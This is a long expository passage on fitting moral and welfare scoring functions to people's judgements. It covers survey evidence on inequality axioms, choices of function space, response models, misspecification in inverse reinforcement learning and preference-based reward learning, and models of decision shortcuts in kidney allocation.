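An axiom that seems obvious when stated in general may not match people's judgements about particular cases. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) tested the principle of transfers on a representative sample of 1,028 people in France. Participants said which of two income distributions was more unequal, for several pairs. They agreed that a standard transfer reduced inequality in only 38% of cases. The figure was 52% among participants who passed four comprehension questions.

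Aymeric and Magdalou illustrate the likely objection with four people whose incomes are 1, 2, 5 and 6. If the third person gives one unit to the second, the incomes become 1, 3, 4 and 6. The poorest person gets nothing and falls further behind the second, while the richest person gives nothing. In a *uniform* transfer, everyone poorer than a recipient receives at least as much, and everyone richer than a donor gives at least as much. Participants accepted uniform transfers in up to 62% of cases, or 67% among those who passed the test questions.

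A rank-weighted function can represent this pattern. With weights of 8, 2, 5 and 1 from poorest to richest, the original incomes score 43. The standard transfer lowers the score to 40, but the uniform transfer, which takes one unit from each of the two richest people and gives one to each of the two poorest, raises it to 47. No sum of φ(u) can represent the pattern for all incomes. If φ curves downwards, every standard transfer raises the sum, and if it doesn't, some uniform transfers don't raise it.

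Aymeric and Magdalou also fitted two functions to each participant's answers. One raised each income to a power and added up the results. The other was an extended Gini function, in which a single number sets how quickly the weights change with rank. The extended Gini function fitted better for 70% of participants. With either function, the estimates for over 80% of participants who passed the test questions were consistent with the principle of transfers, which is odd given how often people rejected such transfers.

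The explanation is probably that the one-number formula can produce only weights that fall all the way from poorest to richest or rise all the way. Someone with weights of 8, 2, 5 and 1 would come out as having falling weights. When Aymeric and Magdalou estimated the weights point by point instead, between 10% and 36% of participants were consistent with the principle of transfers, depending on the method, and 76% to 77% with uniform transfers. (The participants were judging inequality, though, and someone can think a distribution is more equal without thinking it better.)

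Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude from questionnaires and experiments with real money that a large fraction of people reject the principle of transfers. They also warn that general surveys can't test axioms. Someone who adds up utilities and someone who cares only about the worst off may both agree that the government should reduce income differences.

In *Salience and Social Choice*, Schneider and Leland (2019) tested the additive form, the sum of φ(u), more directly. They asked 100 students to make ten choices each between ways of dividing money among ten other students, and carried out some of the choices. No student received money from their own decisions.

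Schneider and Leland tested whether choices stayed the same under three kinds of change. To test separability, they changed the amount given to recipients who got the same under both options, which should have made no difference to the choice. They also made a common group of recipients a larger share of both options, and described the same options in different ways. They found systematic violations in all three tests, and in a further test that applied only to the plain sum. Scale invariance was the only property they tested that held up.

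The test with different descriptions suggests some caution about rejecting the additive functions. If a choice changes when the same outcomes appear in a different layout, no function of the outcomes can explain the change, so the explanation has to go in the response model. Schneider and Leland had built a model in which people pay too much attention to differences that stand out, and it predicted the most common answer to every question. The same habit could account for the violations of separability, in which case the students might have had separable values and applied them unreliably. They might instead have cared about relative position, and the experiment doesn't settle which.

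An analyst who isn't sure whether to use rank weights or a curved φ can use both. Bleichrodt, Doctor and Stolk (2005), in *A nonparametric elicitation of the equity-efficiency trade-off in cost-utility analysis*, studied a function that multiplies each person's φ(u) by a weight for their rank. The sum, the minimum and the Gini function are special cases. They asked 69 students and 208 members of the Dutch public to choose between treatments for a group of newborns. Each treatment gave some children more years of healthy life than the others.

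Bleichrodt and colleagues first kept the sizes of the two groups fixed. They found how many extra years for the better-off children would make up for a certain loss to the worse-off ones, then asked again with the new total as the starting point. Since the rank weights were the same each time, the steps in this series were equally valuable, which gave the shape of φ. They then varied the group sizes to find the weights. The weights showed a preference for equality, but also reflected respondents' failure to account enough for the number of children in each group. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoided options with perfect equality because earlier research had found that these make people overstate their preference for it.

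### Five kinds of space

An analyst can choose a space of functions by setting axioms, by listing particular theories, or by allowing almost any function and fitting it to the answers. The main options differ in how many answers they need and how easy the result is to understand.

| Space | What it excludes | Answers needed | Can people read the result? | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
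| Short menu of theories | Every rule not on the list | Few | Yes | The winner is the best of a bad list |
| Parametric family | Rules that don't follow one formula | More for each adjustable number | Yes | One number absorbs several different concerns |
| Grammar of formulas | Rules that are long or need missing symbols | Many, because there are so many candidates | Yes, if the formula is short | A formula fits by accident |
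| Flexible regression or neural network | Very little | Most, especially with many inputs | Hardly | The function copies mistakes and is unreliable for unfamiliar outcomes |
| Principles in ordinary language | Rules that nobody can put into words | Few, if the list of principles is short | Yes, but they may be vague | The answers depend on who interprets the principle |

A short list of functions, such as the sum, the product and the minimum, is a good choice for finding out which of several known theories comes closest to people's judgements. The analyst can work out every prediction by hand. But one function will rank first even if all three predict badly, so the analyst has to look at its errors as well as its rank.

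A parametric family covers the cases between the candidate theories, and it needs little data if it has few parameters. For power means with known weights, Pardeshi and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. However, the fitted exponent p can be mistaken for a measure of someone's aversion to inequality even when her answers come from some other concern.

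A grammar of formulas specifies the symbols and the ways to combine them, and the search tries the resulting formulas. Suppose the symbols are two utilities, the numbers 1 and 2, and five operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, minimum and maximum. There are 80 formulas with one operation, 3,200 with two and 160,000 with three, though many are duplicates. With so many candidates, some will match a short list of answers by chance. Penalising longer formulas helps, but a formula's length depends on the grammar. The minimum takes one operation here, but would take several if the grammar had only arithmetic and absolute values. The choice of symbols therefore favours some moral views over others before any judgements are collected.

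A neural network can approximate almost any rule, so the analyst doesn't need to guess its form. But the network can't use an input it doesn't have and, as with a reward model, people can't read its rule. The lack of a readable rule may not matter much for prediction within the range of the questions, but outside that range, two networks that fit the answers equally well can give very different scores.

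Principles in ordinary language can express ideas that are hard to write as a formula, such as "help the worse off unless others lose much more than they gain". A person or language model then has to apply the principle to each question. In the choice between (9,1) and (4,4), the worse-off person gains 3 from the equal outcome and the other person loses 5, so the loss is about 1.7 times the gain. An interpreter who takes "much more" to mean at least twice as much picks (4,4), while one who takes it to mean at least one and a half times as much picks (9,1). If the interpreter already knows what most people would say, almost any reasonable principle will appear to fit. The analyst can check for this by giving the same principle to several interpreters and by substituting a principle that should give different answers.

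### How much freedom to allow

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, compared a rigid and a flexible space of functions for settings where people rate something on several criteria and then give it an overall score, as hotel guests and reviewers of scientific papers do. The rigid space contains weighted sums of the criteria. The flexible space contains every *isotonic* function, meaning any function that never falls when a criterion rises. This weak form of monotonicity allows thresholds and any kind of interaction between criteria.

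The flexible space is very large. Six criteria scored from 1 to 5 allow 15,625 possible sets of ratings, and an isotonic function can give each set its own score as long as raising a rating never lowers the score. Kitch and Shah prove that the fitted function's error shrinks to zero as evaluations accumulate, but the guaranteed rate is slow when there are many criteria. Halving the guaranteed error takes roughly four times as many evaluations with two criteria and 64 times as many with six.

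A weighted sum needs much less data, but it can't represent some scoring rules. Suppose a reviewer cares more about soundness in weak papers and more about novelty in strong ones. She scores a paper with 1 for novelty and 2 for soundness above one with 2 and 1, but she also scores a paper with 3 for novelty and 2 for soundness above one with 2 and 3. No weighted sum can match both preferences, because the first requires a larger weight on soundness and the second requires a larger weight on novelty. Kitch and Shah prove that some isotonic functions can't be approximated well even if the analyst adds curves and interactions to the sum. These are worst cases, and the proof doesn't establish how often real evaluators resemble them.

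Choosing the wrong space of functions can also give a misleading picture of which criteria matter. Suppose that a paper passes only if it is both novel and sound, which makes the two criteria equally important. The data contain 10 papers with both qualities, 10 that are only novel and 40 that are only sound. Fitting a weighted sum with no constant term gives novelty a weight of 0.44 and soundness a weight of 0.11. Novelty looks four times as important as soundness only because more of the failed papers were sound than novel.

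Kitch and Shah propose a compromise. Their method fits an isotonic function to the scores, with a penalty for its distance from the nearest weighted sum. This penalty is the λ·C(f) term of the general formula, where C(f) is that distance. A very large λ gives the weighted sum, and a λ of zero gives an unrestricted isotonic function. They choose λ by testing each version on held-out evaluations.

In simulations with two criteria, this method did about as well as the weighted sum when the true rule was a weighted sum. When the true rule was a weighted minimum, the weighted sum had 1.2 times the error of this method with 50 evaluations and over 13 times with 1,000. The weighted sum stopped improving at around 400 evaluations. The choice of function space therefore mattered much more with many evaluations than with few.

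They then applied both methods to four sets of about 200,000 to 370,000 hotel ratings from Tripadvisor. The flexible method predicted overall scores better in every set, but the improvement was small compared with the noise in the ratings. They also estimated how much of each method's error a better function could remove, and this removable error was up to 69% smaller with the flexible method. An analyst who only wants to predict a guest's score might reasonably keep the weighted sum, but one who wants to know how guests combine the criteria has more reason to use the flexible function.

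Kitch and Shah also fitted functions to reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviewers rate each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the overall score. Using a simplified model of the process, they estimated that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the three ratings in the same way.

Even the space of isotonic functions can exclude someone's values. Cooper and colleagues found that some people rated a more satisfied life lower because it lacked challenges, and an isotonic function of satisfaction can account for those ratings only as errors.

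### Signs that the rule is outside the space

Analysts often don't check whether the space of functions they consider is too narrow. Kitch and Shah cite Jones and colleagues (2025), who looked at 83 biomedical papers that relied on a linear model and found that only 15 had directly checked whether the relationship was linear.

One sign is that the best function makes more errors than slips can explain, as the minimum did when it missed three answers in ten. Another is a parameter that changes with the questions. For the respondent with rank weights of 0.625 and 0.375, a power mean fits her tie between (9,1) and (4,4) when p is 0.5. If the analyst adds 10 to every utility, the p that fits the new tie is about −0.9, and if the analyst adds 100 instead, it is about −13. Her aversion to inequality hasn't changed. The fitted p drifts because the power mean family isn't translation invariant. If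 the analyst had pooled the answers and reported one p, the drift would have looked like noise.

Econometricians use a similar idea in the *RESET test*. They fit a linear function, then add the squares and higher powers of its predictions as extra inputs. If the true function is linear, these shouldn't improve the fit. The test doesn't show which function to use instead, so they usually plot the errors next, against each input and against products of inputs. If the errors are large only when two inputs are both high, for example, the function probably needs an interaction between them.

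With enough answers, the analyst can also fit an isotonic function or a neural network as a benchmark. If the benchmark predicts held-out answers much better than the readable formula does, the formula fails to capture part of how the answers depend on its inputs. If the two predict equally well, that is some evidence for the formula, but it doesn't show that the inputs are complete, because the benchmark uses the same ones.

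When people reliably give different answers to questions that look identical in the analyst's data, an input is missing. Dolan and Tsuchiya found such differences when they changed which groups were unequal. Asking people for their reasons also helps. Keswani and colleagues (2025), whose work Kitch and Shah discuss, studied how 20 people thought about priority for kidney transplants and found that half used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

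What to add depends on where the errors occur. If they vary with a feature of the outcomes that the analyst didn't record, such as whether a gap came from effort or luck, the function needs that feature as an input. If they vary with the level of utility, the function may need a threshold or a differently curved φ. If they vary with people's relative positions, it may need rank weights. If they vary with the order or wording of the options, the response model needs to change, because widening the hypothesis space to fit them would mistake a habit of answering for a value. After adding to the space, the analyst should test it on new questions, because an addition chosen to explain old errors will nearly always reduce those errors.

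## Modelling how a judgement becomes an answer

A scoring function needs a response model to predict answers. The power mean with p = 0.5 gives (9, 1) a score of 4 and (4.5, 4.5) a score of 4.5, and the response model turns that difference of 0.5 into a probability for each choice.

The examples so far assumed that a respondent slips one time in ten, whatever the question. That is easy to calculate with, but people probably slip more often when two outcomes are almost equally good. The *logistic* model, also called Bradley–Terry, allows for this:

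P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f(A) − f(B))))

Here f is the scoring function and β measures how closely choices follow it. At β = 0 the respondent chooses at random, with equal odds, and at very high β she almost always picks the outcome with the higher score. For the gap of 0.5 above, she picks (4.5, 4.5) 62% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 4. Between (9,1) and (2,2), where the gap is 2, she picks (9,1) 88% of the time if β is 1 and over 99.9% of the time if β is 4.

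Slips can even be useful, because their frequency indicates how far apart two options are in value. Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. With β set to 1, the formula gives gaps of about 1 and 2, so the second gap is twice the first. If the person never slipped, their choices would reveal only the order of the options. But inferring the gaps this way requires slips to follow the logistic curve. The analyst can check this by asking the same person to choose between A and C, where the gap should be about 3 and the person should pick A about 95% of the time.

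The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an alternative in 1927. In his model, the respondent perceives each score with some normally distributed error and picks whichever looks higher. This gives

P(A over B) = N((f(A) − f(B)) / (σ√2))

where N is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the size of the error. The two models are hard to tell apart on close questions. If both predict 73% for a gap of 1, they predict 95% and 97% for a gap of 3. For a gap of 6, though, the logistic model predicts a wrong answer about once in 400 questions and the normal model about once in 9,000.

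Real respondents get easy questions wrong more often than that, because they sometimes stop paying attention. This can distort the whole fit. Suppose someone answers 20 easy questions, each with a gap of 5, and gets one wrong by clicking carelessly. A logistic model fitted to these answers gives β = 0.59, which implies that she gets questions with a gap of 1 right only 64% of the time. She may be much more reliable than that when she is reading the question. Analysts therefore often add a *lapse rate* ℓ, the share of answers given at random:

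P(answer) = (1 − ℓ) × P(answer under the model) + ℓ/2

With ℓ = 0.04, the predicted chance of a wrong answer never falls below 2%, so one careless click has a limited effect on β.

Ratings need a different link. In a *cut-point* model, the respondent perceives the score with some error, then reports the label whose range it falls in. Suppose the labels are "bad", "fair" and "good", with cut-points at 3 and 7. With logistic error and β = 1, an outcome that scores 4 gets "bad" 27% of the time, "fair" 68% and "good" 5%. The analyst estimates the cut-points from the answers, so doesn't have to assume, as van Praag did, that the labels are evenly spaced. The model can also give two people with the same values different cut-points, because some people use "good" more readily than others, but the analyst then has more numbers to estimate for each person.

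### How a wrong response model changes the values

Suppose a respondent adds up utilities but also favours whichever option comes first, as if that gave each person one extra unit. The questionnaire always puts the equal outcome first. Without this bias, she would be indifferent between (9,1) and (5,5), but with it she is indifferent between (9,1) and (4,4). An analyst whose response model leaves out the bias will conclude that her p is 0.5 and that she is averse to inequality, when she isn't.

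The analyst can't detect this error from the fit, because a power mean with p = 0.5 and no habit predicts the same probabilities as the sum with the habit for every equal outcome compared with (9,1). More answers would only make the wrong estimate more precise. If the analyst puts the equal outcome second in half of the comparisons, the respondent's point of indifference moves between (4,4) and (6,6) depending on the order. The analyst can then recover both the habit and the sum by using a response model with a term for position.

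Researchers can rarely check a response model directly, because nobody knows the respondent's true scoring function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*) avoided this problem by first teaching participants the scoring function for a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step on an ordinary road cost $1. The participants then watched pairs of short clips and said which they preferred.

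AI researchers usually assume that people compare the total reward in each clip:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where R is the sum of the rewards during the clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare *regret*, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. When moves have certain results,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

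Here V is the most reward that the van could still earn from a given position.

For example, suppose the van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. Without the prize for arriving, V(start) is −5. In one clip the van takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the total-reward model predicts that people prefer the first clip 50% of the time. But the first clip ends with V at −3 and has a regret of 0, while the second ends with V at −7 and has a regret of 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

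After removing participants who seemed not to understand the game, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the total-reward model about 54%. Regret described the answers better, but neither model explained most of the variation in them.

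The choice matters more when the aim is to recover the rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that if people's preferences follow regret, unlimited answers identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The total-reward model has no such guarantee, even when people do compare total rewards. For example, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so the predicted preferences stay the same, but the best strategy is now to drive forever and never arrive. If people make no slips, the total-reward model also can't determine whether a gamble is worth taking. Someone who compares clips of a win, a safe option and a loss will rank them in that order whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but an even chance of winning that amount or losing 10 is better than the safe option only at 11.

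With the human answers, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when it had only about 18 to 90 preferences to learn from. With about 180 or more, both models led to near-optimal driving every time. This comparison was fairly favourable to the total-reward model, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clips specifically to help it. Without those clips, the total-reward model led to worse driving than moving at random.

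The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they are judging something unfamiliar. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. Similarly, when a survey about values asks people to compare two policies, one respondent may judge how things turned out and another whether the policy was sensible at the time. It helps to tell respondents which to judge.

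### Which errors are tolerable

No response model is exactly right, so it would be useful to know which mistakes do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for rewards inferred from behaviour. They call a model robust to a particular mistake if an analyst who makes it would still, with unlimited data, infer a reward function equivalent to the true one. "Equivalent" can mean that the same behaviour is best under both functions or, more strictly, that both rank all ways of behaving in the same order.

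Three common models describe how people choose actions. In the first, people always act optimally. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the reward it leads to. In the *maximum causal entropy* model, people maximise reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. For a single choice between two certain outcomes, the last two models reduce to the logistic formula.

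Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the fullest set of results:

| Assumed model | Mistakes that preserve the full ranking | Mistakes that preserve the best behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong noise level | Any pattern of noise in which the best actions are the most likely |
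| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong weight on unpredictability | No simple description |

Under the logistic formula, assuming the wrong noise level changes only the scale of the recovered scores. If a respondent's β is 4 and the analyst assumes 1, the scores are four times too large, but they still rank outcomes and lotteries correctly. The result about best behaviour also has a rough counterpart in surveys. If a respondent picks the outcome she thinks is better more than half the time, the analyst can identify it by asking often enough. The analyst needs the right noise curve only to learn how much better she thinks it is.

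In all three models, even a tiny error in the *discount factor*, the weight that a person gives to a reward one step later, can be serious. Consider a room that people must leave one step after entering. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 can add a reward of 910 for entering and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving without changing any prediction, because 0.91 × 1,000 is 910. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.9, the penalty counts for only 900 and each visit is worth an extra 10. Multiplying the reward and penalty by a million makes the error a million times larger, and the analyst can't rule out these larger values from the observed behaviour. The same problem arises if the analyst is slightly wrong about what each action leads to.

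In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward, but these are worst cases. For example, they prove that even a small error in the observed behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong, but note that the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between everything, which is unlikely. A survey that describes fixed outcomes avoids some of the danger, since the analyst needn't guess how people discount the future or what they expect to happen. The danger returns if the outcomes are spread over many years, or if respondents don't believe the description.

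### Distortions that don't average out

The noise models above all assume that errors are equally likely in either direction. But some errors consistently go one way, and an analyst can easily mistake them for values.

In a simple case, a respondent's true scores for four outcomes are 8, 10, 12 and 14, but the scale stops at 10, so she has to answer 8, 10, 10 and 10. A curve fitted to these ratings flattens at the top, as if improvements stopped mattering once people were well off. The response model should treat an answer of 10 as "10 or more". The analyst then learns less from each top rating, but doesn't mistake the effect of the cap for a real flattening.

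People also tend to neglect quantities, as many of the Finns in Pirttilä and Uusitalo's survey may have done with the transfers to the poor. One way to model this is to assume that people respond to a number n as if it were n^k, with k below 1. If someone's answers imply that helping 10,000 people is only about three times as good as helping 100, then k is about 0.25.

But the same answers would fit a scoring function in which each extra person matters less than the one before. The analyst can ask the respondent whether helping another 100 people is just as important when 9,900 have already been helped. If she says yes, her values are proportional to the number of people helped, and her original answer distorted them. If she says no, the scoring function may need to give each extra person less weight.

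People also struggle to use one scale for things of very different sizes. Someone who thinks four harms have sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 may rate them 1, 4, 7 and 10, because proportional ratings would crowd the first three together at the bottom. An analyst who takes these ratings at face value will conclude that the steps between harms are equal, though the respondent thinks the last step is 100 times as large as the first. A response model in which ratings follow the logarithm of the score would fix this, but only for respondents who answer that way.

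To avoid the long scale, the analyst can ask how many of the smallest harm would be as bad as one of the next smallest, and so on up the chain. However, errors multiply, so if the respondent says 8 instead of 10 at each of three steps, the largest harm comes out as 512 times as bad as the smallest rather than 1,000 times. The analyst can also ask her to rate things of known size, such as distances or sums of money, on the long scale. If she squashes those too, that is some evidence that the squashing comes from how she uses scales and not from her values.

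### Shortcuts

In the models so far, the respondent works out a score from all the information and then reports it imperfectly. Many people seem to do something simpler. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a donated kidney. Each participant chose between two patients in three separate cases and explained their choices. The descriptions covered the years of life each patient would gain, their dependents, time on the waiting list, obesity, working hours and past crimes.

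Three participants considered only whether a patient had dependents, so one child counted as much as two. Four counted time on the waiting list only once it approached the 5 to 10 years that patients on dialysis live on average. Seven ignored small differences even in features they cared about. When the choice was hard, eight relied on a single feature, while four gave each patient points and compared the totals. Many participants thought that assigning weights to features best described what they were doing, but they could say only which weights were larger, not give their values.

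A weighted sum can't represent most of these rules. If having one dependent rather than none adds 2 to a patient's score, having two rather than one must also add 2. Some shortcuts don't correspond to any scoring function at all. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than three years, and consider these patients:

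| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 2 |

Someone using this rule picks B over A and C over B, because in each pair the years are close and the patient she picks has more dependents. But she picks A over C, because a difference of four years isn't close. No set of scores can put B above A, C above B and A above C. An analyst who fits a scoring function to these choices has to treat at least one of them as a mistake, even though all three follow the rule.

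Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn some of these shortcuts from choices. Each person first converts each feature into a contribution, h, and then compares the totals:

P(A over B) = S(h₁(A) + h₂(A) + … − h₁(B) − h₂(B) − …)

S is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic. The model learns a separate set of h functions for each person. If someone cares only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, her h for dependents jumps between 0 and 1 dependents and is flat after that. The model can also let the effect of one feature depend on another. It can't represent the cycle above, because it still gives every patient a score.

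Cousins and colleagues tested the model on kidney choices from two earlier studies, with 15 and 40 participants, and on five simulated people who followed known shortcuts. They fitted each person separately on 70% of the choices and predicted the rest. These are the average shares of correct predictions:

| Model | Study with 15 people | Study with 40 people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
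| Learned h functions | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic with a weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the new model clearly beat the decision tree but hardly improved on the weighted sum. This doesn't show that people were using weighted sums, because a yes-or-no rule and a weighted sum usually pick the same patient. They pick different patients only in certain questions, such as when one patient has one dependent, the other has three, and the rest of the comparison is close. To find out which rule someone uses, an analyst should ask more questions of that kind.

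The main advantage of the learned functions is that they show the shape of a rule. One simulated person gave a patient one point each for having any dependents, being on the waiting list for more than six years, and gaining more years of life than the other patient. The model recovered both thresholds, while the weighted sum and the decision tree didn't make them clear. In the model fitted to one real participant, the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and years of life counted only for patients without dependents. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with 76% for the weighted sum and 70% for the tree. Nobody knows that participant's true rule, so the simulations are stronger evidence that the method works.

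### Is a shortcut a value or an error?

Suppose a hospital wants to use a function fitted to the judgements of someone who considers whether a patient has dependents, but not how many. If the analyst puts this shortcut in the scoring function, a parent of five gets no more priority than a parent of one. If the analyst decides that the respondent cares about every child but simplified to save effort, the shortcut goes in the response model and the parent of five gets more priority. Both versions can predict exactly the same answers, so the analyst can't choose between them on fit alone.

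A person's reasons can help show whether an answer reflects a moral view or just a way of reaching an answer. One participant in the interviews by Keswani and colleagues explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two, and was reluctant to weigh one against the other. That is a moral view, and correcting it would replace the participant's values with the analyst's. Another participant chose by years of life after getting stuck on a hard comparison. This looks more like a way of reaching an answer, and the same person might well weigh other features with more time or help.

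The analyst can also test whether the respondent still uses the shortcut when it no longer saves effort, for example by repeating the question with fewer features or with a summary of how the patients differ. If she starts counting each child, she was probably simplifying. If she still treats one child and five alike, and accepts what this means for the parent of five, the analyst has good reason to include the threshold in her scoring function. If a respondent's choices form a cycle, the analyst can show her all three patients together and ask whether she wants to change any of them.

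Keswani and colleagues think that models should capture people's considered rules, including their shortcuts, but leave out mistakes in applying them. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which rules are considered. Cousins and colleagues build their model on conditions they regard as ideal, such as that the order of the options shouldn't matter, and acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate them. They leave open whether an AI system should follow the process people actually use or an idealised version of it. The actual process is clearly the right target for predicting a person's next choice. If the aim is to set a hospital's policy, I think the analyst should fit both versions and ask the respondent about the patients for whom the two give different answers.

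## Searching the space of functions

The next step is to find the candidate with the lowest total of loss and penalty. If there are only three functions, an analyst can try them all. Larger spaces need other methods because an analyst can't try every value of p or every formula.

### Fitting a short menu

With only a few candidates, the analyst fits each one and compares the losses. The response model has at least one adjustable number, which the analyst should fit separately for each candidate. This applies even to the minimum, which has no adjustable numbers of its own.

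Letting each candidate have its own slip rate can change the result a lot. With the rate fixed at 0.1, the respondent who picked the equal outcome in seven choices out of ten gave a loss of 7.6 under the minimum and 16.4 under the sum. If each candidate's rate can instead vary up to 0.5, the minimum fits best at 0.3, with a loss of 6.1, and the sum fits best at 0.5, with a loss of 6.9. At that rate, the sum predicts her choices no better than a coin toss. The gap in loss shrinks from 8.8 to 0.8, so most of it came from assuming that she rarely slips.

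### Searching a family with adjustable numbers

For power means with equal weights, the analyst can calculate the loss at many values of p and keep the value with the lowest loss. This becomes impractical if each person also has an unknown weight. With 18 people, trying ten values for each of the 17 free weights (the weights add up to 1, so the other 17 determine the last) would take 10¹⁷ calculations for every value of p.

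Pardeshi and colleagues use a grid for p and *gradient descent* for the weights. In gradient descent, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats this until the loss stops falling. The whole search goes as follows:

1. Set p to −3.5.
2. Run gradient descent on the weights from several starting points. One gives everyone equal weight, and each of the others gives nearly all the weight to a single person, which makes 19 starts for 18 people.
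3. Keep the weights with the lowest loss.
4. Raise p by 0.1 and repeat, up to 3.5.
5. Choose the p with the lowest loss, along with its weights.

The search covered 71 values of p and took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. If the data are noisy comparisons, it fits the noise level along with the weights. With p fixed, the loss from any single answer has no false local minima in the weights, which makes the descent easier. The total loss over many answers can still have them, but the search usually reached a loss close to that of the true weights.

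The number of comparisons needed for d people is of order log d when the weights are known. Pardeshi and colleagues show that it rises to order d log d when the weights are unknown. Going from 10 people to 1,000 therefore triples the number needed if the weights are known, but multiplies it by 300 if they aren't.

The number of people, d, affects how many comparisons are needed even when p is the only unknown. As p rises, the choice between (9,1) and (4,4) switches only once, at 0.5. With many people, the better outcome can switch back and forth several times. Adjusting p can then match more patterns of answers, including accidental ones, and ruling those out takes more comparisons. If the decision-maker instead gives each outcome a numerical welfare score, and the weights are known, the number of scores needed does not grow with d. This is because the power mean never falls as p rises, so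 each score indicates whether p should be higher or lower.

Random mistakes also increase the number of comparisons needed. If a share ρ of the answers are wrong, that number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 when 10% are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested the search on data from a US nonprofit that delivers donated food. An earlier project had estimated how 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipients valued sending a donation to each of hundreds of organisations, based on eight features such as travel time and local poverty. These utilities came from real people, but Pardeshi and colleagues simulated the welfare judgements by picking a value of p and a set of weights, calculating the resulting judgements, and adding noise. The experiment therefore shows whether the search can recover a known rule, but not which rule anyone at the nonprofit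 would use.

With numerical scores and a true p of 2.72, the estimates got closer to the truth as the noise fell and the data grew. With comparisons and a true p of −1.62, the fitted function predicted well, but the estimates of p varied much more than when the true p was +1.62. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing p has less effect on the loss when p is negative, so the fitted function can have the wrong p and still predict nearly every answer. This is a problem for income, because people's comparisons of whole societies often imply an α above 1, which is the same as a negative p.

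The problem isn't inherent to power means, though. With two equally weighted people, the logarithm of the power mean changes exactly as fast at −p as at p. An analyst should plot the loss against p for the questions asked to see how flat it is.

### Building formulas from symbols

If the space is a grammar of formulas, the search has to choose the formula's structure as well as its constants. This is called *symbolic regression*. One common method starts with many short random formulas, fits the constants in each and discards those with high losses. It then alters the rest, for instance by replacing a plus sign with a minimum or moving part of one formula into another, and repeats the process many times.

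A longer formula can usually fit better, so the search keeps the best formula at each length and leaves the analyst to weigh length against accuracy. Suppose a respondent uses the earlier rank-weighted function, with weights of 0.625 and 0.375, but makes small errors when she rates outcomes. She gives (9,1) a rating of 4.1, (4,4) 3.9, (19,11) 14.2, (6,2) 3.4 and (10,10) 10.1. With x and y for the two utilities, the search might keep these formulas:

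| Formula | Symbols | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| min(x, y) | 3 | 4.37 |
| (x + y)/2 | 5 | 0.37 |
| 0.625·min(x, y) + 0.375·max(x, y) | 11 | 0.016 |
| a + bx + cy + dxy + ex², with fitted constants | 21 | 0 |

The last formula has five adjustable numbers for five ratings, so it reproduces the ratings exactly, including their errors. But it scores (1,9) at 6.3 and (9,1) at 4.1, though these outcomes differ only in who has which utility.

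The search picks a different formula depending on the penalty that each symbol adds to the total. At 0.1 per symbol it picks the plain average, at 0.01 the rank-weighted function, and at 0.001 the polynomial. The analyst can use held-out answers to choose between these penalties.

*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an engineering example of a successful search, for a formula that predicts how many charging cycles a lithium-ion battery will last. From many voltage measurements, the search arrived at a formula with a single input, in which expected life falls along a line whose slope changes at one threshold. The formula explained 83% of the variation in battery life among 40 batteries kept for testing. Human judgements are likely to be harder to fit because they are less consistent than battery discharge.

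### Using a neural network as a guide

Besides showing how much a readable formula misses, a neural network can help find the questions that the formula gets wrong.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, did this for choices between gambles. The participants were making choices about their own money, not moral judgements. The data covered 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier set. They fitted each model to about 9,000 pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others.

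They began with expected utility, which values a gamble at

V = u(x₁)·q₁ + u(x₂)·q₂ + …

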